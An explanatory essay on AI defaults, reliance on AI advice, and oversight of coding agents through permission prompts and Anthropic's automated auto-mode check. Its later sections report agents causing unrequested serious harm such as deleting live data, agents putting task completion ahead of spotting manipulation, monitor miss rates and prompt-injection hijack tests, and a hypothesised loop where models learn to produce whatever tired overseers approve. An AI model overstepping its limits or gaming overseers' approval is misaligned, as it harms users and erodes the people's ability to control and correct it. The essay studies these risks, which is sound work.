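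AI Mode replaced the results page people were used to, and many more of them removed the extension before the two weeks were up. Others installed a second extension that made Google show a plain page of links, and Agarwal and Sen counted them as dropouts too. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group, which averaged about 4 out of 5. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so the true average would be lower still.

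The dropout also makes the figures on clicks in AI Mode unreliable as estimates of AI Mode's effect, but it is useful evidence about defaults. Participants would lose a bonus payment if they uninstalled the extension early, and some found a technical workaround instead. People who hardly notice a summary above their links may go to considerable lengths to avoid a default that replaces the links.

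### Firefox's off switch

Mozilla released a control for blocking Firefox's AI features in 2026. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), writes that the company hurried the control out partly because his remarks about bringing AI into the browser had caused a backlash, but that "almost nobody used it". In the months after its release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. They were more likely to turn off features close to generative AI than features such as translation.

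The roughly 96% of users who did not press the button are not necessarily content. Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. He thinks users mainly value being able to opt out, which may be true, but the number who did not do so cannot establish it.

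The share of users who turn AI off is *a* × *q*, where *a* is the share who know about the switch and have considered using it, and *q* is the share of those people who would rather have all AI off. Mozilla's figure of 1% fits low and high values of *q* equally well. If 34% of Firefox users never think about the setting, the share estimated in the search experiment, and the other 66% all know about the switch, then *q* is only 1.5%. But *q* could be 30% if only one user in thirty knows about the switch and has considered using it.

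People who objected strongly may also have left Firefox during the backlash, before the switch existed, so the count would not include them. If Mozilla based its numbers on the usage data Firefox sends it, the count would also leave out anyone who has turned off that reporting, and those people may well be warier of AI than most.

Mozilla could distinguish between these readings with an experiment that randomly assigns its users to three groups. The first would see no message about the switch, the second would see a notice that it exists, which they could ignore, and the third would have to choose between keeping AI and blocking it before they could continue browsing.

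| Reading | What Mozilla would see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Users are content | Few people block AI in any of the three groups |
| Users do not know about the switch | Many more block AI after the notice than without it |
| Users know about it but never get round to it | The notice changes little, and the compulsory choice changes a lot |
| Those who objected have left | Few block AI in any group, but more people than usual stopped using Firefox between the backlash and the arrival of the switch |

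Mozilla could not tell from the experiment alone whether users were content with the AI or had left Firefox, since few people would block AI in either case. It would also need its records of how many people stopped using Firefox and when, and ideally a survey asking them why.

Even a correct count of contented people would include some who don't use AI. Someone who never opens a chatbot in the browser has little reason to block it, so she leaves the switch alone, just as an enthusiast does. Data on how often people use each feature would show how many such people there are. Counting only people who use the all-or-nothing switch also misses some who object to AI, because the switch removes translation too. A person who dislikes generative AI but reads foreign news will turn off particular features instead, so the 3% is probably a better guide to active objection than the 1%.

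### Licences at work

At work, an employer often pays for an assistant and puts it into programs that staff already have open all day. The best evidence on the effects of this comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text inside Word, Outlook and Teams. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment that randomly assigned licences among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Nearly 40% of the workers with a licence used Copilot regularly during the six-month study. Those who used it spent half an hour less each week reading email and finished documents 12% faster.

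Even with the cost paid and the button in plain view, most participants did not become regular users. The experiment covered an early version of the product, and today's assistants can do far more, so the share of regular users may well be higher now. But the number of licences a firm has handed out still measures availability rather than use.

These results also differ from those on AI Overviews because the summaries appear without any action by the user, whereas Copilot mostly requires a click. The 40% therefore measures deliberate and continued use. The time savings are evidence of benefit, which the router and Mozilla figures do not provide.

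The experiment does not show how much giving out licences by default adds compared with giving them on request, because the comparison group could not request one. To find that out, an employer would have to give licences automatically to one random group of staff and on request to another. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in the automatic group became regular users, while 35 of every 100 in the other group requested a licence and nearly all of them used it regularly. The default would then have added about five regular users per 100 employees and required 65 more licences. If only 10 had requested one, the default would have added about 30 regular users, most of whom would otherwise have missed something useful because they did not make a request.

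## Does added effort make people use AI more carefully?

An employee who uses an AI assistant every day can still use it badly, either by accepting incorrect output (**over-reliance**) or by rejecting correct output (**under-reliance**). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the two, describes good use as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

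Designers usually add friction to reduce over-reliance on AI. But people can accept fewer wrong answers just by trusting all of the AI's answers less, and they will then reject more right answers too.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose Dana, the accounting firm's employee, asks an AI 100 questions about tax rules. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and she decides whether to accept each answer. The table compares her decisions without friction and with two hypothetical kinds of friction.

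| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Friction that makes her warier of every answer | 64 | 8 | 40% | 20% | 76 |
| Friction that helps her spot mistakes | 76 | 8 | 40% | 5% | 88 |

Both kinds of friction halve over-reliance, so a study that measured only over-reliance would rate them equally. But general wariness leaves Dana with fewer good decisions than she made without any friction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, therefore recommends measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

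Whether general wariness helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose friction lowers over-reliance by *o* percentage points and raises under-reliance by *u*. Good decisions increase only if (1 − *a*) × *o* is greater than *a* × *u*, that is, when *a* is below *o* / (*o* + *u*). In the table, wariness has *o* = 40 and *u* = 15, so it helps with an AI that is right less than 73% of the time and does harm with a better one. At 80% accuracy, Dana rejects 8 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones out of every 100. This is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

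People rely on AI both too much and too little. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer still gave a wrong answer in 281 of 481 cases. Their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, though the AI alone was right 78% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, which is a reason to be careful with measures that only discourage use.

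### How friction could help

*Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) uses "positive friction" to mean delay or effort that benefits the person who faces it. It may restrain an impulse, as a waiting period does, or interrupt something people do without thinking. A related term, "cognitive forcing", means making people stop and reason before they can go on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

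Designers of AI tools have several ways to do this:

- An extra click before the AI's answer appears gives the user a moment to ask whether she needs help.
- If the answer appears only on request, she starts on the problem herself and may finish without asking.
- If she has to answer first, she has something to compare with the AI's answer, and a disagreement warns her that at least one of them is wrong.
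- During a compulsory pause, a quick yes saves no time, so she may as well read what is on the screen.
- A question about the AI's assumptions directs her to its approach, where a well-written draft can hide a mistake.

The extra click and the request button affect how often she sees the AI's answers but do little to help her judge them, which is the purpose of the other three.

Early results suggested that added effort can make people more careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. Explanations seem to help mainly when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

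Later tests of forcing have had less consistent results. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forms of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted uncertain parts of it, or left the answer implicit. Over-reliance fell, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

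### An extra click

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of an extra click on 100 people in the United States. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high-school computer science and high-school biology. One group could press a button to see a language model's answer, while the other sometimes had to press a second button as well.

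Participants first answered five quiz questions per topic. The added friction, a second button, appeared only on topics where they had outscored the model. The button came with the question "Do you really want to see the prediction?" and an estimate of how many questions out of ten the model and the participant would each get right.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often on every topic, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Use fell even in biology, where nobody had outscored the model and so nobody faced the second button. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover and suggest that people generalised from the topics where they had learned the model was weak, or became more confident in themselves. Both explanations are plausible, since the friction group gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on all four topics and tended to rate their own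 performance higher.

The model had done at least as well as every participant on the biology quiz, so participants were probably wrong to look at its answers less often, even if the effect was too small to show up in their scores. Friction on one task may therefore lead people to rely too little on AI in another.

The experiment cannot show that people used the model more carefully. Collins and colleagues did not record what participants would have answered before seeing the model's choice, so they could not tell whether a click had helped. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to double-check. The second button also combined a small effort with a statement that the participant was better than the model, and either could have discouraged people from clicking. That statement was sometimes wrong, because a person who knows 60% of the answers in a topic has about a one-in-three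 chance of getting at least four out of five on a quiz.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan of their steps, either before the finished work or alongside it. A user can check the plan to see whether the AI has understood the task, or approve it without checking. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published a comparison of prompts designed to make people examine such plans.

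They gave 214 people in the UK and the US five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with an AI-written plan and draft. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) and carried it over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, responded to any prompts, rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four conditions:

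- 45 people had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan.
- 50 people chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- 59 people did both.
- 60 people saw no prompt and clicked "Proceed".

Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or treated a sound plan as sound. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy and the lowest over-reliance, and on both measures it did significantly better than the group that considered a change or failure. No other difference in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance was significant, so no prompt did significantly better than the "Proceed" button.

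Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless call the assumptions prompt the most effective, but a statistical model in their appendix that adjusts for the task and participants' characteristics reverses the order. It estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for people without a prompt and 58% for those who considered a change or failure. The researchers describe this as consistent with the main results. The model may have right and wrong answers swapped, which would also explain why it makes the tasks with planted errors look easier when participants did worse on them. Without a correction, the experiment is poor evidence that any of the prompts improved people's judgement.

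The experiment is better evidence that people can change their minds without judging well. The assumptions prompt led more people to revise their readiness rating than the "Proceed" button did, although that difference was no longer significant after adjustment. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts often sent participants back to source documents they had skimmed or ignored. That looks like more careful work, but the larger experiment did not show that people who saw a prompt caught more errors than people who didn't.

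In their diabetes study, Chen and colleagues also found that AI-generated questions asking people to reflect on the suggestions did not significantly improve accuracy. But with only 18 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Friction that depends on trust

If general wariness is the problem, a designer could add friction only when a person is likely to trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with science questions, and tested related ideas with doctors who diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

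Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

In the science task, some participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance and improved their final answers. Other participants, whenever their trust was below 5, saw a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before its advice appeared. This did not make them more willing to accept good advice, probably because they had nothing to examine while they waited, unlike the first group. No group had a pause on every question, so the experiment cannot show how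 much limiting the pause to moments of high trust helped.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared explanations matched to users' level of trust with explanations shown all the time. Showing reasons to doubt the advice when trust was high cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing reasons to believe it when trust was low cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing either kind all the time helped less, and sometimes made decisions worse. Matching explanations to trust would be hard in a product, however, because developers would need a way to measure how much each user trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from the history of each session but could not reliably identify when it was high or low. Outside an experiment, people also seldom learn straight away whether the advice was right.

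### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A designer can also leave out the AI's conclusion and show only the material behind it, so that the user gets help with searching but has to decide for herself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers compared giving people no assistance with nine ways of showing them some or all of the second AI's work, using about 72 people for each.

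The main results cover 280 sentences on which the checking AI had low confidence. When its verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. No other display improved accuracy when the AI was right without detectably reducing it when the AI was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the AI was right but fell below the unassisted level if it was wrong.

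Withholding information does not always help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggestions from an AI. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This may differ from the fact-checking result because some explanations are easier to check than others. A person can follow a complete path and add up its length, whereas a persuasive argument about a factual claim may be as hard to check as the claim itself. Jain and colleagues' result also applies to cases where the AI was unsure, while some fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where it was more confident.

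### Better judgement or just less use?

Friction can clearly reduce how often people consult an AI or accept its mistakes. There is much less evidence that it makes them better at telling good output from bad. That ability improved most clearly when people had quotations from sources, reasons why the AI might be wrong, or similar material to consider. The ten-second pause helped without such material, but that result comes from one task with about 30 people per condition.

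Thinking harder also does not give people knowledge they lack. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On questions where the model had low confidence, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the suggestions were right but did not rise significantly where they were wrong. Current leading models are far stronger than GPT-5-mini, so on many tasks there will be even fewer mistakes that users can recognise by stopping to think.

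Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to the same pause the hundredth time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that earlier studies of over-reliance mostly used multiple-choice questions, unlike most office work. Jain and colleagues are a partial exception on both counts. When they returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, who by then had more practice, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, seeing the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A design that helps new staff may need to change as they learn the job. There is separate evidence on whether people keep paying attention when an agent repeatedly asks for approval.

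### Why friction tends to disappear

Users often dislike the friction that helps them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Ghosh and colleagues' participants, by contrast, found two prompts more helpful than one, although the second brought no measurable improvement. A company that chooses designs by user preference could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

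The time lost to friction is also easier to notice than the mistakes it prevents. If Dana has to wait ten seconds before approving each of her sixty daily drafts, she loses ten minutes a day. Suppose the wait helps her catch one extra mistake a day. Ten minutes is well spent if the mistake is a wrong tax figure, but it is a lot of time to spend on a clumsy greeting. Either way, she notices every wait, and she may never learn what would have happened if she had sent the draft uncorrected.

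Companies have their own reasons to remove friction. Chen and Schmidt describe a wider preference for "frictionless" products, and a firm that tracks daily users will notice people leaving before it notices them making better decisions. OpenAI reportedly lost daily users when its router sent more questions to slower models, and it later favoured faster answers. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people to abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, while professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may tolerate the effort. Employers in those fields also have more reason to insist on friction, because they pay for mistakes as well as staff time.

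Even where friction stays in place, it helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that it did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and the forcing used in the psychiatric study failed particularly among people who don't enjoy it. If a product makes friction optional, the people who turn it off may well include many of those it was meant to protect.

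## Do people check an agent's actions when it must ask permission?

Permission prompts require more effort from people than was added in question-answering experiments. The person has to judge an action before it happens, often from a single line of code, and the agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

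### The choices a coding agent offers

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code manual, describes how much the agent may do before it has to ask.

| Arrangement | Name in Claude Code | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | Manual mode | A prompt before most file edits, commands and uses of the network. Work stops until she answers. |
| Follow standing permissions | Rules, and modes such as "accept edits" | Nothing for actions she has already allowed, and a prompt for most others. |
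| Let an automated check decide | Auto mode | Work that carries on without routine prompts, and a notification when the check blocks something. |
| Run without asking | Bypass mode | Almost no prompts, whatever the agent does. |

Standing rules work alongside the modes. A programmer who tires of approving the same test command can add a rule that allows it without a prompt. She can also write a rule that forces a prompt, or one that forbids a command in every mode. Some prompts also let her turn off prompting altogether by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

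In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions instead of the person. It blocks actions that look destructive, go beyond what the person asked for, or would send private data elsewhere. The agent then usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person for permission. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a separate reviewing agent gives the final approval.

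A programmer can also ask for a plan first. The agent then reads files and explores the problem, but normally it can't edit the source code until she approves a written proposal. She can approve the plan and leave the individual actions to the automated check, approve it and review each edit herself, or ask the agent to revise it. This lets her make one decision about the whole task while changing course is still easy.

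### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code while Manual mode was still the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic did not offer auto mode to the public until late March, and then only as a preview, so users who stopped approving actions did not yet have its automated check as a substitute.

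Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Both trends make sense if people change how they supervise. People who read each command before it runs can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they stop approving commands, they have to step in while the agent is working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving individual steps to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

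The change in habits could account for the whole rise, but only if people interrupt about twenty times as often once they stop approving actions. Suppose they interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve actions and 21% in sessions where they don't, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. If 20% of sessions use full auto-approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. Anthropic did not publish separate rates for the two kinds of session. If the real difference is smaller, something else contributed too.

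Anthropic suggests one possible explanation, that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. These users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it came out had averaged about five a day.

An interruption is weak evidence that someone caught a mistake. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session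 between August and December 2025. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, since its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

### Does watching catch mistakes?

People monitor agents best when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks, didn't look for evidence that would expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

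The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several described supervising in this way. One rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex ran in the background. A third called the failure to check "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

Monitoring is probably most effective in programming, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. But a command that deletes the wrong files or sends private data to the wrong place may finish without an error message, in which case a person who waits for signs of trouble will see none until the damage is done.

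Supervision has also been imperfect on ordinary websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that click through web pages on a person's behalf. The pages contained 16 types of "dark pattern", interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. One type was a harmful preselected setting, which the agent had to change to avoid the harm. In another case, an agent signing up to follow a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising, because the wording led it to treat consent as part of the task.

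Tang and colleagues then compared people working alone, the best-performing agent working alone, and the agent with a person who could watch, override and resume it. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the manipulative designs, but the pair still fell for some of them. Supervisors' attention narrowed, and following the agent added to their mental load. People working alone tended to go along with familiar designs out of habit, while agents often put finishing the task first even when they had recognised the manipulation. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are far behind today's, so it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would be fooled. People's difficulty in following the agent while watching the page is less likely to have gone away.

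### The evidence for changing the default

In August 2026, Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. Its explanation, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

The 97% approval rate does not show that people were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. If 97 in every 100 were harmless, approving 97 could be perfect judgement. The 39% rejection rate for plans includes people who wanted changes as well as people who saw a danger, since rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual actions, but not that they are good at finding dangers in plans.

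Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system). Almost all of them had at least one rule that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

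The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the results follow from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
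| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond the automated check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester for every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, compared with about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people over time. The drop is still consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much.

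But fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. Even early on, people missed about five dangerous commands in six. Presumably the professional testers had clicked through many such prompts in earlier work, or had trouble recognising dangerous code. If so, showing fewer prompts would help, but people would still catch far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

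### Who has the new default

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August for individual subscribers and the Team plan. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some would be asked once whether they wanted to switch. The new default therefore mostly reached people who had never chosen a mode. Some of them had been reading their permission prompts carefully and lost a check they were using. People who had deliberately set the agent to bypass all checks had more to gain from the new default, but kept their setting unless they agreed to change it.

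In August, auto mode remained opt-in for customers on the Enterprise plan and those who reach Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators had time to review it. On 28 September, Anthropic made it the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan and provider, unless someone had set a different mode. By late November, the manual listed one exception. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Administrators at other organisations can choose another default or turn auto mode off.

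On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers already have this default in Claude Code. The announcement gave no date for extending it to the other apps on Enterprise plans, but Anthropic said it would email administrators beforehand.

Extending these findings from coding to office work goes beyond the published evidence. Anthropic notes that its August data are specific to Claude Code. An assistant that handles correspondence and bookings carries different risks from one that edits code. Its users may be better at spotting an email to the wrong client than a dangerous command, but worse at noticing other problems. Nobody has published an equivalent of the 1,053-tester study for office work.

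Anthropic sets a different default for runs with nobody present. Since October, Claude Code has started in Manual mode when a script launches it without specifying a mode. Because nobody is there to respond, the agent can't take an action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic built the automated check, commissioned the test of it and benefits if people leave its agent running for longer. It reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic's stake in the results doesn't make them wrong, but an independent replication would be very useful.

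The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. Programmers working on their own projects may well be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the automated check's rate. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made some of them more alert than usual.

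A larger gap is that the comparison counts only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless, so judging the 89% also requires knowing how many safe commands the check blocked. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one block, but that figure does not show how many of those blocks were needed.

The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes and the percentages apply only to sessions that the safety systems had flagged. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Knowing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode would show which mode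 had the higher overall rate.

Doing better than people who approve requests by reflex is also a low standard. The experiment did not test a person who gets three requests a day, each with an explanation of what could go wrong, or an agent that works in a sealed environment, where a dangerous command can do little damage. Auto mode may be better than ordinary prompting but worse than either of these alternatives.

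The remaining 11% matters more as people leave agents to do more. At the rates in the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If switching to auto mode led agents to attempt eight times as many, no fewer would get through than before. A 25% increase in output is far smaller than that. But the switch also encourages people to leave agents working for hours, when nobody is likely to notice the first sign of damage.

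Outside firms ran two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried the check on artificial attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were deliberately hard and that the 7% does not describe normal use. Trajectory Labs used hidden instructions to try to hijack three recent Claude models in auto mode, making 720 attempts on each, and none succeeded. Even without an automated check, only 0.09% of attempts on recent Claude models succeeded on average, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves. Neither firm's test compared the check with a human reviewer.

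The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is a better solution than constant approval. But he points to the 11% that would have got through, wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions, and doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise certain kinds of hostile software. He would rather deny an agent access to any data or tools that could do harm if someone tricked it.

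The main advantage of Willison's approach over permission prompts and automated review is that it does not depend on anyone recognising a bad action. But it makes agents less useful. An agent with no access to a firm's client records can't leak them, but it also can't use them to answer clients' questions. For work that needs such access, a person or an automated reviewer still has to judge the agent's actions.

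### Does supervising wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly designed prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to do her own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can absorb them, so she starts approving out of habit. Over months, she also gets less practice at the work itself, which makes her less able to recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails.

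Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train their models on approvals as a sign of success, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve most readily, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. People would then examine the work even less, and their approvals would become a worse guide for the next round of training.

The evidence for these claims varies. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim about lost skill is based on research into older kinds of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and users' accounts of their own experience. For example, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and have not shown that it happens.

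They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs authority to act, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. In Anthropic's February data, experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones, which suggests that people do adapt. But they adapt by watching for trouble, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who do this miss defects that cause no visible failure.

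Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and include automated checks among their remedies. They want these checks to handle properties that need no human judgement and people to make the decisions that do. Auto mode goes further, because by default its check also decides on many actions where the right answer depends on what the user wants.

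### What to ask a person, and how often

It makes sense to ask users to approve an agent's plan, because this takes only one decision per task and users know what they want better than any automated check does. The 39% rejection rate suggests that they will often use the chance to say no. They may still miss flaws, though, and prompting people to think harder brought no clear improvement in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers treated a plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do. An agent that needs to depart from an approved plan in an important way should therefore ask again.

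An agent should ask permission before each irreversible action, even if the plan mentioned it. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model's classification of individual actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask permission for about 8 of them. Fixed rules should trigger at least some of these requests, because an automated check that misjudges an action as safe will not send it to a person for approval. In Claude Code, for example, a programmer can use auto mode and still require a prompt before the agent sends changes to a shared code repository. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

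Prompts need to be better as well as rarer. People missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would probably approve eight requests quickly if each showed only a line of code. The request could state in plain words what will change, who will be affected and whether anyone can undo it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering alternatives, so that the person does more than accept or reject a single proposal. Experiments on question-answering are consistent with this, since people's judgement improved most when they had material to examine.

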